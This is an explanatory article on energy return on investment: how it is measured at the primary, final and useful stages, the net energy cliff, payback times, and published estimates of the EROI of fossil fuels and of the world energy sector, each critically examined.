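# The energy return of the whole economy and the surplus left for growth

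## What energy return is and how it relates to growth

Energy return on investment (EROI), or energy return for short, is the energy that a source delivers divided by the energy used to deliver it. It can be calculated for a single oil field, a wind farm or a whole country's energy industry. A return of 10 means that ten units come out for each unit that goes in. At a return of 1, the source delivers only as much energy as was used to deliver it, which leaves none for the rest of the economy. Net energy analysis, the field that studies energy returns, grew out of ecology and engineering. Some of its practitioners use the ratio to draw conclusions about how fast an economy can grow, or whether it can grow at all.

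If an economy's wells, mines and power stations deliver 100 units of energy this year, it must use some of that energy to get another 100 next year. It needs fuel for drills and pumps, electricity for refineries, and energy to make the steel, turbines and panels that replace worn-out ones. If this takes 10 units, the energy return is 100/10 = 10, and 90 units remain for everything else. The economy stays the same size if households and businesses consume all 90, but it gets more than 100 units in later years if part of the 90 goes into additional power stations and machines. Ecologists reason about organisms in the same way. *Comparing Apples to Apples* (Murphy, Carbajales-Dale and Moeller, 2016) gives the example of a plant that cannot grow because it captures just enough energy to cover its own metabolism.

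### Stages and inputs

A figure for energy return means little unless the reader knows the stage at which the energy was measured. Aramendia, Brockway and colleagues (2024) distinguish three stages in *Estimation of useful-stage energy returns on investment for fossil fuels*. Primary energy is energy as extracted from nature, such as crude oil. Final energy is what reaches the user, such as petrol or electricity. Useful energy is what the user's device delivers, such as the motion of a car, the heat in a room or the light from a lamp. Every conversion loses some energy, and refining and transport also use energy.

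*Energy Return on Investment of Major Energy Carriers* (Murphy, Raugei and colleagues, 2022) uses an invented example to show how energy return depends on the stage at which it is measured. One resource yields 100 units of energy for 1 unit spent on extraction, and another yields 100 for 4, so their returns at the point of extraction are 100 and 25. Processing and delivering either one as a usable fuel takes another 9 units, which lowers the returns at the point of use to 100/10 = 10 and 100/13 = 7.7. The first resource's return is four times the second's at extraction, but only about 30% higher at the point of use. It is therefore a mistake to compare crude oil at the wellhead with solar electricity entering the grid, although this comparison is common in the older literature.

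The energy spent also comes in two kinds. Direct inputs are the fuel and power the energy industry uses, such as diesel burned in a drilling rig. Indirect inputs are the energy that went into the goods, services and equipment it buys, such as the energy a steelworks and a machine shop used to make the rig. Direct inputs are easier to find in energy statistics. To estimate indirect inputs, analysts have to trace supply chains, often by converting spending into energy with a rough factor for each industry. *Methodological Guidelines on Net Energy Analysis of Photovoltaic Electricity* (2021), from IEA PVPS, a solar research programme under the International Energy Agency, recommends counting both kinds but leaving out items such as insurance, which normally appear only as sums of money.

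Analysts disagree about how to count energy that a producer burns from its own output. For example, a gas field might bring up 100 units, burn 10 of them in its own compressors and buy equipment that took 5 units to make. Some analysts divide the full 100 by 15 and get a return of 6.7. Others divide the 90 units that leave the field by the same 15 and get 6. One can also treat the 10 units as a loss, like a leak, and divide 90 by 5 to get 18. Norway and Cavalié (2026) argue for this last method in *What Do EROIs Measure?*, saying that the other two mostly track how efficiently the field handles its own gas. For US oil and gas production in 2007, their method raises the estimated return from about 11 to between 15 and 24.

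They warn that a gap this large could make the same energy system look safe or close to crisis. That is a fair warning about how the system is described, but the surplus in the example is 100 − 10 − 5 = 85 units whichever ratio one reports.

### The net energy fraction and the cliff

The subtraction also gives a general formula. Write G for gross output, including what the energy sector uses itself, and I for everything the sector spends. Since EROI = G/I, the spending is I = G/EROI. What remains is

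G − I = G × (1 − 1/EROI),

and dividing by G gives the net energy fraction, the share of gross output left after the energy sector's own needs:

net energy fraction = 1 − 1/EROI.

| Energy return | Spent on getting energy, per 100 units of output | Net energy fraction | Gross output needed to leave 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.3 | 96.7% | 103 |
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 111 |
| 5 | 20 | 80% | 125 |
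| 3 | 33.3 | 66.7% | 150 |
| 2 | 50 | 50% | 200 |
| 1.2 | 83.3 | 16.7% | 600 |

A fall in the return from 30 to 10 lowers the surplus from 96.7 units to 90, a loss of about 7%, but more than a third of the surplus is lost when the return falls from 5 to 2, which takes it from 80 units to 50. The losses differ because the share of energy that the energy sector itself uses is 1/EROI, which changes little while the return is high and rises steeply as the return approaches 1. In a graph with the return falling from left to right, the net energy fraction stays almost level for a long way and then drops sharply. This drop is called the "net energy cliff", a name that Hall (2017), in *Will EROI be the Primary Determinant of Our Economic Future?*, credits to the energy analyst Euan Mearns.

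The curve steepens gradually, so where the cliff begins is a matter of judgement. Hall puts it at a return of about 10, while Norway and Cavalié see a steep decline below 10 to 15. In the table, even a return of 5 leaves four-fifths of the energy for other uses, so it is not obviously a disaster. The last column shows the effect of lower returns more clearly. To supply the rest of the economy with 100 units, an energy sector with a return of 1.2 has to produce 600, more than five times as much as one with a return of 10. Most of that 600 would go to running and replacing the sector's own wells and power stations.

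Hall places pre-industrial England in the lower rows. By his account, getting food, firewood and fodder took between a third and a half of all economic activity between 1300 and 1750, from which he infers a return of 2 or 3. With fossil fuels, the share dropped to between 5 and 10%. The implied returns are rough because they come from shares of economic activity, not measured energy flows, but they show that a society can exist at a low return, though England had little left over for growth.

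### Payback time

The ratio contains no time. A return of 10 could mean ten units back within a year or ten units back over a century, and for growth the difference is enormous. The measure that does contain time is the energy payback time: how long an energy system must run to produce the energy that was needed to build it. For a system with a steady yearly output,

EROI = lifetime / energy payback time.

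IEA PVPS gives the example of a ground-mounted solar plant in a place with average sunshine. Each square metre takes 3,130 megajoules to build, operate and dismantle, and produces 26,400 megajoules of electricity over 30 years. Dividing the energy produced by the energy used gives a return of about 8.4. The payback time, which is how long the plant takes to produce as much energy as it uses over its life, is about 3.6 years.

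The 3,130 megajoules are primary energy, but the 26,400 are electricity. In a grid that turns only 30% of its primary energy into electricity, each unit from the panel saves more than three units of primary energy. Counting that saving as the panel's output raises the return to 28 and cuts the payback time to about 13 months. This higher return depends on the surrounding grid, and it falls as solar and wind power displace inefficient thermal power stations. Because the two methods give payback times that differ by a factor of about three, a reported payback time is ambiguous unless the study says which method it used.

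### Lifetime returns and yearly flows

The return described so far compares all the energy an installation delivers over its life with all the energy it requires. Energy statistics are annual, however, and many published figures for countries and for the world divide one year's energy output by the energy invested in that same year. Several researchers, including Murphy and colleagues in their 2022 review, call this ratio a power return on investment because it compares two yearly flows of energy.

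The period over which energy return is measured makes little difference for fossil fuels. In an IEA PVPS example of a coal plant, mining, processing and delivering a kilogram of coal takes 2.3 megajoules, while the kilogram's share of building, running and dismantling the plant is only 0.11 megajoules. Nearly all the energy is therefore used in the same year as the output it supports. A solar or wind plant needs almost all its energy input before it delivers any energy, so its first-year return is very low. Its second-year return would be very high, because only maintenance would count against the output, but Murphy and colleagues note that this figure is rarely published.

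The same thing happens to an entire industry when it grows. Suppose a solar panel takes 10 units of energy to make and then delivers 4 units a year for 25 years. Its lifetime return is 100/10 = 10, and its payback time is two and a half years. An industry with 25 such panels, one of each age, delivers 100 units a year. One panel wears out each year and takes 10 units to replace, so the industry's yearly return is also 10.

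Now the industry expands, making five panels in a year instead of one. This uses 50 units of energy, so its yearly return drops to 2, even though the panels themselves haven't changed. The next year, 29 panels deliver 116 units. If the industry had made ten panels instead of five, the return that year would have been 1, leaving no surplus, and making eleven would have required energy from elsewhere. *Methodological Guidelines on Net Energy Analysis of Photovoltaic Electricity* (Raugei, Frischknecht and colleagues, 2016), the first edition of the solar guidelines, describes this pattern in the real industry, where net output is low or even negative during a rapid build-up and rises once many panels are running.

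A poor yearly return in a fast-growing energy sector is thus weak evidence against the technology. But the 50 units that went into new panels were not available to households or anything else that year, however much energy the panels return over their lifetime. In an industry that has stopped investing and relies on old equipment, the yearly return is misleadingly high, because it is higher than the industry can sustain.

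The panel industry also shows why payback time matters so much for growth. Suppose a different panel also takes 10 units to make but delivers 10 units a year for ten years, so its lifetime return is also 10. Ten of these panels deliver 100 units a year, and one wears out each year, so upkeep again takes 10 units. This industry matches the first on every measure in the table. But if it uses 50 units to make five new panels, it has 14 panels the next year and delivers 140 units. With the same return and the same energy invested, output grows by 40% instead of 16%, because each panel returns the energy used to make it in one year instead of two and a half.

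In Greentech Media's *Examining the Limits of Energy Return on Investment*, Michael Liebreich, an energy analyst and a sharp critic of energy return, counts a source that returns 10 units over 10 years as equal on an annual basis to one that returns 20 over 20 years, because both give one unit a year. He adds that even a modest return could be useful if it came back within days or weeks. Mearns, whose cliff is based on the ratio, agreed with him. Liebreich goes a little too far, since the longer-lived source needs replacing half as often, and an economy that ran on it would use 5 of every 100 units for upkeep instead of 10. The ratio measures that burden well, but it doesn't show how quickly the energy comes back.

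A real growth rate depends on more than these two numbers. In *Deriving an Improved Dynamic EROI to Provide Better Information for Energy Planners*, the time a type of power plant would take to double its own capacity depends on the energy and time needed for construction, the share of output the plant uses itself, its lifetime, and the share of its rated capacity it actually delivers. The panels in the toy example above are installed instantly and need no factory, so their growth rates are far too high.

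### Where the idea came from

Proposals to describe economies in physical units go back to the 1880s, when the physicist Rudolf Clausius wrote about the energy stocks of nature. The oil crisis of 1973 and 1974 made them politically influential. IEA PVPS recounts that Senator Mark Hatfield sponsored a US law requiring new energy technologies to be assessed for their "potential for production of net energy".

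The energy return ratio grew out of the ecologist Charles Hall's study of migrating fish in a North Carolina creek in the early 1970s. Hall found that the food at their destination more than made up for the energy they spent on the journey. He and others then applied the idea to fuels. Cleveland, Costanza, Hall and Kaufmann published returns for the main US energy sources in *Science* in 1984, and Hall, Cleveland and Kaufmann published a book in 1986. Later authors usually cite these two works as the start of the modern concept.

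The main worry was depletion. People use the best deposits first, so the return on a fuel should fall over time unless technology improves fast enough to compensate. Hall, Lambert and Balogh (2014) argue in *EROI of different fuels and the implications for society* that as the return falls, a larger part of output and economic activity goes into getting energy, which leaves less for the discretionary spending that often drives growth. Economists have never found this very convincing. One of their objections, as Hall reports it, is that energy is only one of the costs of producing energy, so a low return does no harm if the other costs are small enough. Hall replies that capital and labour also become more expensive when the energy sector absorbs more of them.

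That exchange changes in a fully automated economy, where robots and computers do all the work. Labour no longer limits growth, and growth forecasts for such an economy are far higher than any rate on record. Its machines and power plants must produce more machines and power plants, much as the panel industry had to make its own panels. A low energy return would leave little output to reinvest, and a long payback time would slow growth even if the surplus were large.

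## The energy return of the world's fossil fuels, from extraction to use

Coal, oil and gas supply most of the world's energy, so the size of the surplus depends heavily on their energy return. Published estimates range from below 2 to above 100, and much of that spread arises because analysts measure the output at different stages. Each step from the ground to the user loses some of the fuel's energy and requires the industry to spend more, so the return is lower when measured closer to the user.

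The table follows 100 units of fossil energy from the ground to the user. Paul Brockway of the University of Leeds and his colleagues estimated the return of 30 at extraction, which covers 1995 to 2011. Aramendia and colleagues estimated the returns of 8.5 and 3.5, which are for 2020. The 70 units that reach users are an assumed round number, and the remaining entries are calculated from these figures.

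| Stage | Energy left | Energy spent so far | Energy return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary (coal, crude oil, raw gas) | 100 | 3.3 | 30 |
| Final (petrol, delivered gas, electricity) | 70 | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| Useful (heat, motion, light) | 29 | 8.2 | 3.5 |

The energy spent rises from 3.3 units at extraction to 8.2 by delivery, which lowers the return more than the loss of 30 units in power stations, refineries and pipelines does. After delivery the industry spends no more energy, and the return drops from 8.5 to 3.5 only because engines, boilers and motors waste more than half of what they receive. The same barrel of oil has a different return at each of the three stages, so a low return at the last stage doesn't mean that energy has become scarcer.

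### At the well and the mine

Oil and gas companies report their spending in dollars, but few countries record how much energy the industry uses. In *A Preliminary Investigation of Energy Return on Energy Investment*, Gagnon, Hall and Brinker (2009) therefore estimated energy use from spending. They multiplied what publicly traded companies spent on exploration, development and production by the energy the industry uses per dollar. Only the United States and Britain published enough data to calculate this factor, which was about 20 megajoules per dollar in 2005. They then divided the companies' energy output by their estimated energy use, which gave a return of about 26 in 1992, 35 in 1999 and 18 in 2006.

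The drop after 1999 comes from a surge in spending. The companies produced 25% more oil and gas in 2006 than in 1999, but their spending more than tripled, from $121 billion to $381 billion. Some of the extra money paid for more drilling in harder places, but some presumably covered higher prices for rigs and steel, which don't take more energy to make when they cost more. Gagnon and his colleagues tried to correct for this by calculating a separate energy factor for each year. However, their US figures came from a census taken every five years, and the last one they could use was from 2002. The lowest returns in the series therefore depend partly on extrapolating from 2002 through four years in which spending more than doubled.

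Their sample was also limited to about a quarter of world production in 1992 and 41% in 2006. It left out fully state-owned companies such as Saudi Aramco, which they assumed were about as efficient as the others. They drew a straight line through their 15 yearly values and found that, if the trend continued, the return would fall to 1 in about three decades. That result deserves little weight because the line fits the data loosely, and a line from 1992 to 1999 would have pointed upwards.

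Court and Fizaine (2017), in *Long-term estimates of the energy-return-on-investment*, go back much further, to 1800 for coal, 1860 for oil and 1890 for gas. Few records of spending exist for such a long period, so they start from prices. Taking out the producer's profit gives the cost of a unit of fuel, and the world economy's average energy use per dollar, its energy intensity, turns that cost into energy:

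EROI = gross margin / (price × energy intensity).

The gross margin here is 1 plus the profit rate. In an invented example, a thousand megajoules of gas sell for $5, the producer earns 10% on its costs, and the world economy uses 10 megajoules per dollar. The gas costs $4.55 to produce. Spending that much uses about 45 megajoules, so the energy return is 1,000 divided by 45, or about 22.

By this method, the return on oil peaked at around 50 and the return on gas at around 150, both in the 1930s and 1940s, and both have declined since. The return on coal, by contrast, has broadly risen since 1800 and was about 80 in the last decade of the series, which ends in 2012. None of the three fuels had its best return at the start, even though people tend to use the best deposits first, because early drilling and mining methods were poor. For oil, depletion began to outweigh better technology after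 about 70 years.

The trends in these curves are more believable than their levels. Prices include profits from market power, so when exporters hold back supply, the calculated return falls even though the wells are as easy to pump as before. Energy companies also buy more steel and fewer services than the average business, so each dollar they spend probably uses more energy than the world average. If it uses 50% more, every return in the series drops by a third. For the years both series cover, Court and Fizaine's figures for oil and gas average about 20% higher than those of Gagnon and his co-authors.

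Even the rise in coal's return comes partly from the method. World energy intensity fell from about 30 megajoules per dollar in 1800 to about 10 in 2012, in 1990 dollars. That fall alone triples the calculated return on a fuel whose price stays the same. The calculation is right if mining became more energy-efficient at the same pace as the whole economy, but nobody has the records to check this.

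Court and Fizaine also project the returns forward with a formula adapted from earlier work:

EROI = ε × G(ρ) × H(ρ).

Here ρ is the share of the recoverable resource already extracted, and ε is the highest return the resource could reach. G is a technology factor that rises along an S-shaped curve towards 1 as the industry gains experience. H is a depletion factor that shrinks exponentially as the resource runs down. With these curves, coal's return peaks between 2025 and 2045 at about 95 (±15), while oil's return falls below 10 in 2035 and below 5 in 2061.

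Much of that decline is built into the formula. Court and Fizaine define the recoverable resource as whatever people can extract at a return of at least 1, and they set H so that the return reaches 1 when the resource runs out. The fitted maximum for oil is about 44, so the formula makes the return fall to the square root of that maximum, or 6.7, by the time half the oil is gone, whatever happens in real oil fields. The projections are therefore much weaker evidence than the historical series.

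### At delivery

Analysts measuring the return on petrol, delivered gas or electricity have to add up all the energy the industry uses between the well and the user. Brockway and colleagues took the direct inputs from the International Energy Agency's world energy balances. These list the energy that oil fields, coal mines, refineries and power stations use for their own operations, separately from the fuel they convert into something else. For example, the gas a refinery burns to heat crude oil is an input, but the crude itself is a raw material.

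Both Leeds studies estimate the indirect inputs using Exiobase, a set of input-output tables that covers the world economy and records how much each industry buys from every other industry. In a procedure called hypothetical extraction, Aramendia and colleagues remove the fossil fuel industry from the tables and calculate how much less energy the other industries would then need. The difference is the energy that went into supplying the fossil fuel industry, including the energy used by a chemical plant that sells to a refinery, by the chemical plant's own suppliers, and so on back along the chain. These indirect inputs make up 18% of all the energy spent on oil products and 33% of the energy spent on gas.

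Brockway and colleagues found a return of about 30 at extraction, in line with earlier work, but only about 6 at delivery. For electricity it may be as low as 3, according to the University of Leeds' 2019 announcement of the study, *Fossil fuels offer a poor return on energy investment*. The return on electricity is much lower because most fossil-fuelled power stations lose more than half of their fuel's energy as heat. If coal arrives at a power station with a return of 8 and the station converts 40% of its energy to electricity, the return on the electricity is at most 3.2. Since electricity lowers the combined return to 6, the return on fuels that users burn directly must be higher than 6. If electricity had a return of 3 and made up a fifth of the final energy from fossil fuels, the return on the rest would be about 8.

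The announcement also quotes co-author Lina Brand-Correa as saying that the return at the finished fuel stage fell by roughly 23% from 1995 to 2011. The paper gives 11% for that stage, so the 23% probably refers to extraction. The 11% drop is more important because it adds more to the energy spent per 100 units of output. At a return of around 6, it raises that energy by about two units, from roughly 16 to 18. A 23% drop at extraction, say from 34 to 26, raises it by less than one unit.

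Brockway said that measuring at delivery "puts us much closer to the precipice", meaning the net energy cliff. The curve is indeed steeper at a return of 6 than at 30, but measuring at a later stage did not move the world economy along it. If the return on delivered fossil energy is about 6, it was already close to that in 1995, and economies still grew. The level is therefore less worrying than it sounds, and the danger depends on how fast the return falls. Michael Carbajales-Dale, a net energy researcher at Clemson University who was not part of the team, told Duncombe (2019), in *Fossil fuels less efficient than earlier estimates*, that the study allowed a "much better comparison" with renewables than older measures did. He also asked for more transparency in such comparisons.

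Five years later, Aramendia, Brockway and colleagues published a longer series in which the return at delivery fell from 9.6 in 1971 to 8.5 in 2020, well above the earlier figure of about 6. The difference in years covered is unlikely to explain the gap, because the longer series includes the whole period of the shorter one and changes slowly. The later study uses newer editions of both the energy balances and Exiobase, and it calculates direct inputs with a more detailed model of energy flows between energy industries.

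How analysts count losses can make an even larger difference. Suppose that 100 units of energy leave refineries and power stations, 8 of them are lost in pipelines and power lines, and the industry uses 10 units to run its operations. If analysts subtract the losses from the output, the return is 92/10 = 9.2. If they count the losses as energy used by the industry, it is 100/18 = 5.6. The surplus is 82 units either way. Aramendia and colleagues subtract losses from the output, which gives the higher ratio. This choice alone could explain a gap as large as the one between 6 and 8.5.

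Aramendia and colleagues also use gross output, which includes the energy the industry needs for itself. If they used net output and all of that energy came from the industry's own production, the return would be exactly 1 lower, at 7.5 instead of 8.5. They count fuel that a refinery burns from its own output as energy spent. Leaving it out would give a higher return, but they could not do so because the energy balances do not separate it from energy the industry buys. Finding 6 in one place and 8.5 in another does not show that the return has improved.

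The return of 8.5 is also an upper bound, because it leaves out the energy needed to make the industry's equipment, buildings and other capital. Exiobase records how much each economy invests but not which industry does the investing, so the fossil fuel industry's share is unknown. The omission could matter because, in Gagnon and colleagues' data, exploration and development made up two-thirds of oil and gas companies' spending in 2006, and much of that money pays for wells and platforms. But the same researchers estimated that materials and supplies accounted for only about a tenth of the energy used in extraction. If capital added 10% to all the energy spent, the return at delivery would fall from 8.5 to 7.7.

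### As heat, motion and light

The useful-stage return also depends on how well cars, boilers and lamps convert the fuel. If η is the share of final energy that devices turn into useful energy, then

useful-stage EROI = η × final-stage EROI.

Aramendia and colleagues estimated η from a database of the devices that use each fuel in each country. Their world averages for 2020 imply an η of 3.5/8.5, or about 41%. Gas has a return of 10.7 at delivery and 9.5 at the useful stage, which implies an η of 89%, because much of it is burned in boilers and furnaces that waste little energy. Oil has a far lower η because so much of it is burned in engines.

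| Fuel | Useful-stage return, 1971 | Useful-stage return, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | 14.3 | 9.5 |
| Coal products | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| Oil products | 1.96 | 2.04 |
| All fossil fuels | 2.9 | 3.5 |

The average energy return for all fossil fuels is much closer to that of oil than to those of coal and gas, because a fuel with a low return uses most of the energy spent. Getting one unit of useful energy takes half a unit of energy for oil and about a tenth of a unit for gas. An equal mix of the two has a return of 3.3, compared with 5.8 for a simple average of their returns.

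The split between oil and gas is uncertain, however, because the energy balances report the energy used to process gas under oil and gas extraction as a whole, and the researchers divided it evenly between the two fuels. This probably makes oil look somewhat worse than it is and gas slightly better, but it does not affect their combined figure of 3.0.

The return varies as much between uses as between fuels. In 2020 it was 14.1 for low-temperature heating, such as warming rooms and water, 8.0 for medium-temperature heating, 2.8 for mechanical work and 1.6 for road transport. Heating has a high return because burning fuel for heat wastes little energy and because gas, the fuel with the highest return, supplies much of the heating. These figures exaggerate heating's advantage because a unit of heat is counted as equal to a unit of motion, although motion can turn entirely into heat and heat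 can only partly turn back into motion.

At the useful stage, the average fossil fuel breaks even at a return of about 0.41, because the ratio divides useful energy by final energy, and each unit of final energy that the industry spends would have given other users only about 0.41 units of useful energy. The return of 1.6 for road transport is therefore not as close to break-even as it would be if the break-even value were 1. With a return of 3.5, the industry takes up 0.41/3.5, or 12%, of the useful energy that its output could provide. The return at delivery, 8.5, gives the same share (1/8.5). Putting 3.5 into the formula for the net energy fraction would imply a share of 29%, more than double the correct figure.

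The return at the useful stage is most informative when one kind of energy replaces another. An electric motor wastes much less energy than a petrol engine, so renewable electricity needs a return of only about 4.6 at delivery to match the average fossil fuel's return at the useful stage. The return at delivery is a better measure of the share of energy that the fossil fuel industry itself uses.

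### The trend since 1971

The energy return on fossil fuels at delivery fell 11% in 49 years, from 9.6 to 8.5, which raised the energy spent per 100 units delivered from 10.4 to 11.8. Losing 1.4% of delivered energy over half a century has little effect on an economy, because other changes in energy use over such a long period are far larger.

Brockway and colleagues found the same percentage fall in 16 years instead of 49, about three times the pace. The difference greatly affects projections. A return of 8.5 falling at the slower pace would take about two centuries to reach 5, while a return of 6 falling at the faster pace would take about 25 years. At a return of 5, four-fifths of the energy would still be left for other uses, but the steep part of the curve would be much nearer. The longer series is the better basis for a trend because a few unusual years affect it less, although it too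 has gaps. Its researchers could calculate indirect inputs only for 1995 to 2015. For all other years they applied the average ratio of indirect inputs to output from that period, so the decline before 1995 comes entirely from the energy the industry used directly.

Neither pace fits the common claim that fossil fuels have a very high but quickly collapsing return. That claim comes mostly from extraction-stage series, such as those for oil and gas. In these series, a fall in the return from 100 to 50 means spending only one more unit of energy for every 100 produced.

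At the useful stage, the average return rose from 2.9 to 3.5 because devices improved faster than the return at delivery declined. The figures imply that the efficiency η rose by more than a third, from about 30% in 1971 to 41% in 2020. The useful-stage return rose most for coal, barely changed for oil and fell by a third for gas. Gas users already turn nearly nine-tenths of the fuel into useful energy, so better boilers can do little to offset a lower return at delivery.

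This rise reflects changes in factories, homes and vehicles more than in the fossil fuel industry, and it has a limit, because no engine or boiler can turn more than all of its fuel into useful energy. More efficient devices may also take more energy to make, and the useful-stage return does not count that energy. Aramendia and colleagues say only that the return "may have slightly increased". Because the figures at both ends of the series rely so heavily on estimates, the evidence supports a flat useful-stage return more firmly than a rising one.

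## How much of the world's energy goes into producing energy

The return on fossil fuels alone does not show how large the surplus of the whole economy is, because the energy sector also includes dams, nuclear plants, wind farms and firewood. In *Estimate of the societal Energy Return on Investment (EROI)*, Dupont, Germain and Jeanmart found that the entire sector worldwide had a return of 9.4 on final energy in 2018, which means that a little over a tenth of that energy went back into producing energy.

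The model divides the world economy into two sectors. The energy sector produces final energy, and a "final sector" makes everything else, represented as a single all-purpose good that people can consume or use as equipment. The energy sector's indirect inputs are the goods and services it buys from the final sector and the equipment it replaces.

### The account for 2018

The figures for direct inputs come from International Energy Agency (IEA) statistics. World final consumption in 2018 was 416.1 exajoules (EJ), where one exajoule is a trillion megajoules. This includes 38.4 EJ of oil, gas and coal that factories turned into plastics and other products instead of burning, which Dupont and colleagues subtract. They add the 35.1 EJ that the energy industry used itself and the 9.3 EJ that leaked away in power lines and pipelines, because the sector had to produce that energy too:

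416.1 − 38.4 + 35.1 + 9.3 = 422.1 EJ.

Some of the energy industry's own use went into processing the raw material for plastics, so the paper assigns 9.2% of that use to the final sector. The remaining 31.9 EJ of own use and the 9.3 EJ of losses add up to 41.2 EJ, or 9.8% of the energy produced.

Estimating the indirect part takes more steps because the records are in dollars. Households and governments spend about 4% of their budgets on energy, which implies an average price of about $15 per thousand megajoules in 2010 dollars. At that price, the energy sector's sales to everyone else came to about $5.8 trillion. Its value added (sales minus payments to suppliers) was about 6% of world output, or $4.4 trillion. The sector therefore paid about $1.4 trillion for goods and services. It also owned about $16.5 trillion of equipment with an average life of 25 years, so about $0.7 trillion wore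 out that year.

To turn these sums into energy, the researchers multiply them by 1.72 megajoules per dollar, the average energy use of the final sector.

| Energy spent in 2018 | EJ | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Own use and distribution losses | 41.2 | 92.1% |
| Goods and services bought | 2.4 | 5.4% |
| Equipment worn out | 1.1 | 2.5% |
| Total | 44.7 | 100% |

The gross return divides all the energy produced by all the energy spent:

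gross EROI = 422.1 / 44.7 = 9.4.

The net return counts only the energy that leaves the sector:

net EROI = (422.1 − 41.2) / 44.7 = 8.5.

The formula for the net energy fraction requires the gross return of 9.4 and gives 1 − 1/9.4, or 89%. The energy sector therefore uses about 11% of its output and leaves about 377 EJ for other uses. Much of that keeps the rest of the economy running, and the same study estimates that only 39% of final energy is available for consumption and growth.

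Dupont and colleagues' account covers a single year, but rapid expansion does not lower the return they calculate, because they count only the equipment that wears out, not new construction.

### How firm the estimate is

The researchers varied their estimated quantities over plausible ranges, and the return stayed between 8.7 and 10. The share of household and government budgets that goes to energy made the most difference. Raising the energy sector's share of the world's equipment from 3% to 10% lowered the return only from 9.6 to 9.3. The result is so stable because direct inputs, which the researchers took from statistics and did not vary, make up 92% of the total.

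A return of 10 is not believable, however. It would require the sector's value added to equal its sales revenue, which would mean that the world's energy companies buy no goods or services.

The true return is probably below 9.4, because the factor of 1.72 megajoules per dollar is probably too low. The factor is the final sector's energy use divided by all of its sales, including sales between businesses. If a machine shop buys $47 of steel and services to make a valve that it sells to a refinery for $100, the factor covers roughly the energy that the shop used, but not the energy that went into the steel. Tracing the whole supply chain would nearly double the factor. If indirect inputs were twice as large, at about 7 EJ, the return would fall to 8.7.

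Indirect inputs could be even larger. Excluding distribution losses, they make up 10% of the energy spent in this account. Aramendia and colleagues found 18% for oil products and 33% for gas, even without counting equipment. If indirect inputs made up a quarter of the total, they would be about 11 EJ and the energy return would be about 8. Dupont and colleagues note that their split between direct and indirect inputs agrees with three earlier studies, but two of those assumed a split of about nine to one instead of measuring it.

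Leaving out distribution losses changes the result more than any of these corrections. If the 9.3 EJ of losses counts as neither output nor input, the return rises to 11.7, while the surplus stays at 377 EJ.

The figure of 11.7 is close to the return of 12 for 2015 in MEDEAS, a model of the world's energy system and economy by Iñigo Capellán-Pérez and colleagues. They built their estimate from studies of individual energy sources, adding the storage, spare capacity and grid connections that wind and solar power need. The agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't independently confirm the figure, because the MEDEAS team also used the IEA's data on the energy industry's own energy use.

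These returns are well above the value of about 6 that Brockway and colleagues found for delivered fossil fuels. Dupont and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences in how the two teams estimated indirect inputs and to their own inclusion of energy sources besides fossil fuels. Firewood and other biofuels have a particularly large effect because they supply nearly a tenth of final energy, yet the statistics record almost no energy spent on producing them. This is partly because families who gather wood don't report their work as an energy input.

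### Whether the share has changed

The table repeats the direct part of the calculation for a later year. It uses the United Nations Statistics Division's world energy balances for 2018, from the *2021 Energy Statistics Pocketbook* (2021), and for 2022, from the *2025 Energy Statistics Pocketbook* (2025). The last three rows follow the method of Dupont and colleagues.

| EJ | IEA, 2018 | UN, 2018 | UN, 2022 |
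|---|---|---|---|
| Final consumption | 416.1 | 414.0 | 426.0 |
| Of which not used as energy | 38.4 | 39.1 | 43.3 |
| Energy industry's own use | 35.1 | 39.1 | 39.2 |
| Distribution losses | 9.3 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Final energy produced | 422.1 | 423.5 | 431.9 |
| Used or lost by the energy sector | 41.2 | 44.9 | 45.2 |
| Share used or lost | 9.8% | 10.6% | 10.5% |

The share hardly changed between 2018 and 2022. The energy industry's own use stayed almost the same, with about 1 EJ less coal and 1 EJ more oil, while final consumption grew by 3%. Four years are too few to show a trend, but a flat share fits the slow decline in the return on fossil fuels since 1971.

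The figures differ far more between the two sources than between the two years. For 2018, the UN figure for own use is 4 EJ higher than the IEA figure, presumably because the two organisations classify some plants differently. Comparing the IEA's 2018 figure with the UN's 2022 figure would therefore show an increase that never happened. With the UN's figures, the return for 2018 would be 8.7 instead of 9.4, as low as the worst case in the sensitivity test. That test held own use fixed and so left out one of the largest uncertainties.

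All these shares refer to final energy, so they exclude the energy lost when power stations turn fuel into electricity. Conversion losses came to 143 EJ in 2022, more than three times the energy sector's own use and losses in the table, and nearly four-fifths of them occurred in plants that produce only electricity. They account for most of the difference between 619 EJ of primary energy and 426 EJ of final consumption. Analysts who start from final energy treat these losses as fuel that never became output, not as energy invested.

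### Energy that producers use on site

As in the earlier example of the gas field, analysts can count the energy that a producer burns from its own output as an investment or as a loss. Norway and Cavalié write the three resulting methods as formulas, where OUT is the energy that leaves the producer, SC is its self-consumption, and IN is the energy that went into the goods and services it buys:

internal EROI = (OUT + SC) / (IN + SC)

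standard EROI = OUT / (IN + SC)

external EROI = OUT / IN

Suppose an oil field brings up 100 units of energy, burns 20 of them on site and buys equipment that took 4 units to make. The internal return is 100/24 = 4.2, the standard return is 80/24 = 3.3, and the external return is 80/4 = 20. The surplus is 100 − 20 − 4 = 76 units.

Norway and Cavalié argue that only the external return measures what society gains. If the field produced twice as much with the same equipment and still burned a fifth of its output, the surplus would rise from 76 units to 156. The external return would double to 40, but the internal return would rise only from 4.2 to 4.5. They also imagine a "Horn of Plenty", a source that needs nothing from outside. The table shows what happens as the oil field's purchases shrink to zero.

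| Energy in purchases | Internal EROI | Standard EROI | External EROI | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 20 | 76 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 80 | 79 |
| 0 | 5 | 4 | Infinite | 80 |

If the producer uses a share α of its output, the internal return of a Horn of Plenty is 1/α and the standard return is (1 − α)/α. In the example, α is 0.2, so the internal return is 5 and the standard return is 4. Both would be the same whether the source supplied one house or the whole world. Norway and Cavalié therefore propose calling both returns "energy return on consumption".

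They are right that the external return measures the energy delivered for each unit that the rest of the economy puts in, but the other ratios can still be informative about the surplus. Applied to the internal return, the formula for the net energy fraction gives 1 − 24/100 = 76%, which is exactly the share of gross output that is left. Applied to the external return, it gives 95%, the share left of the 80 units that leave the field. The standard return gives 70%, which is neither share. The same field can appear at different points on the net energy cliff only if someone puts different ratios into the formula and treats the results as the same share.

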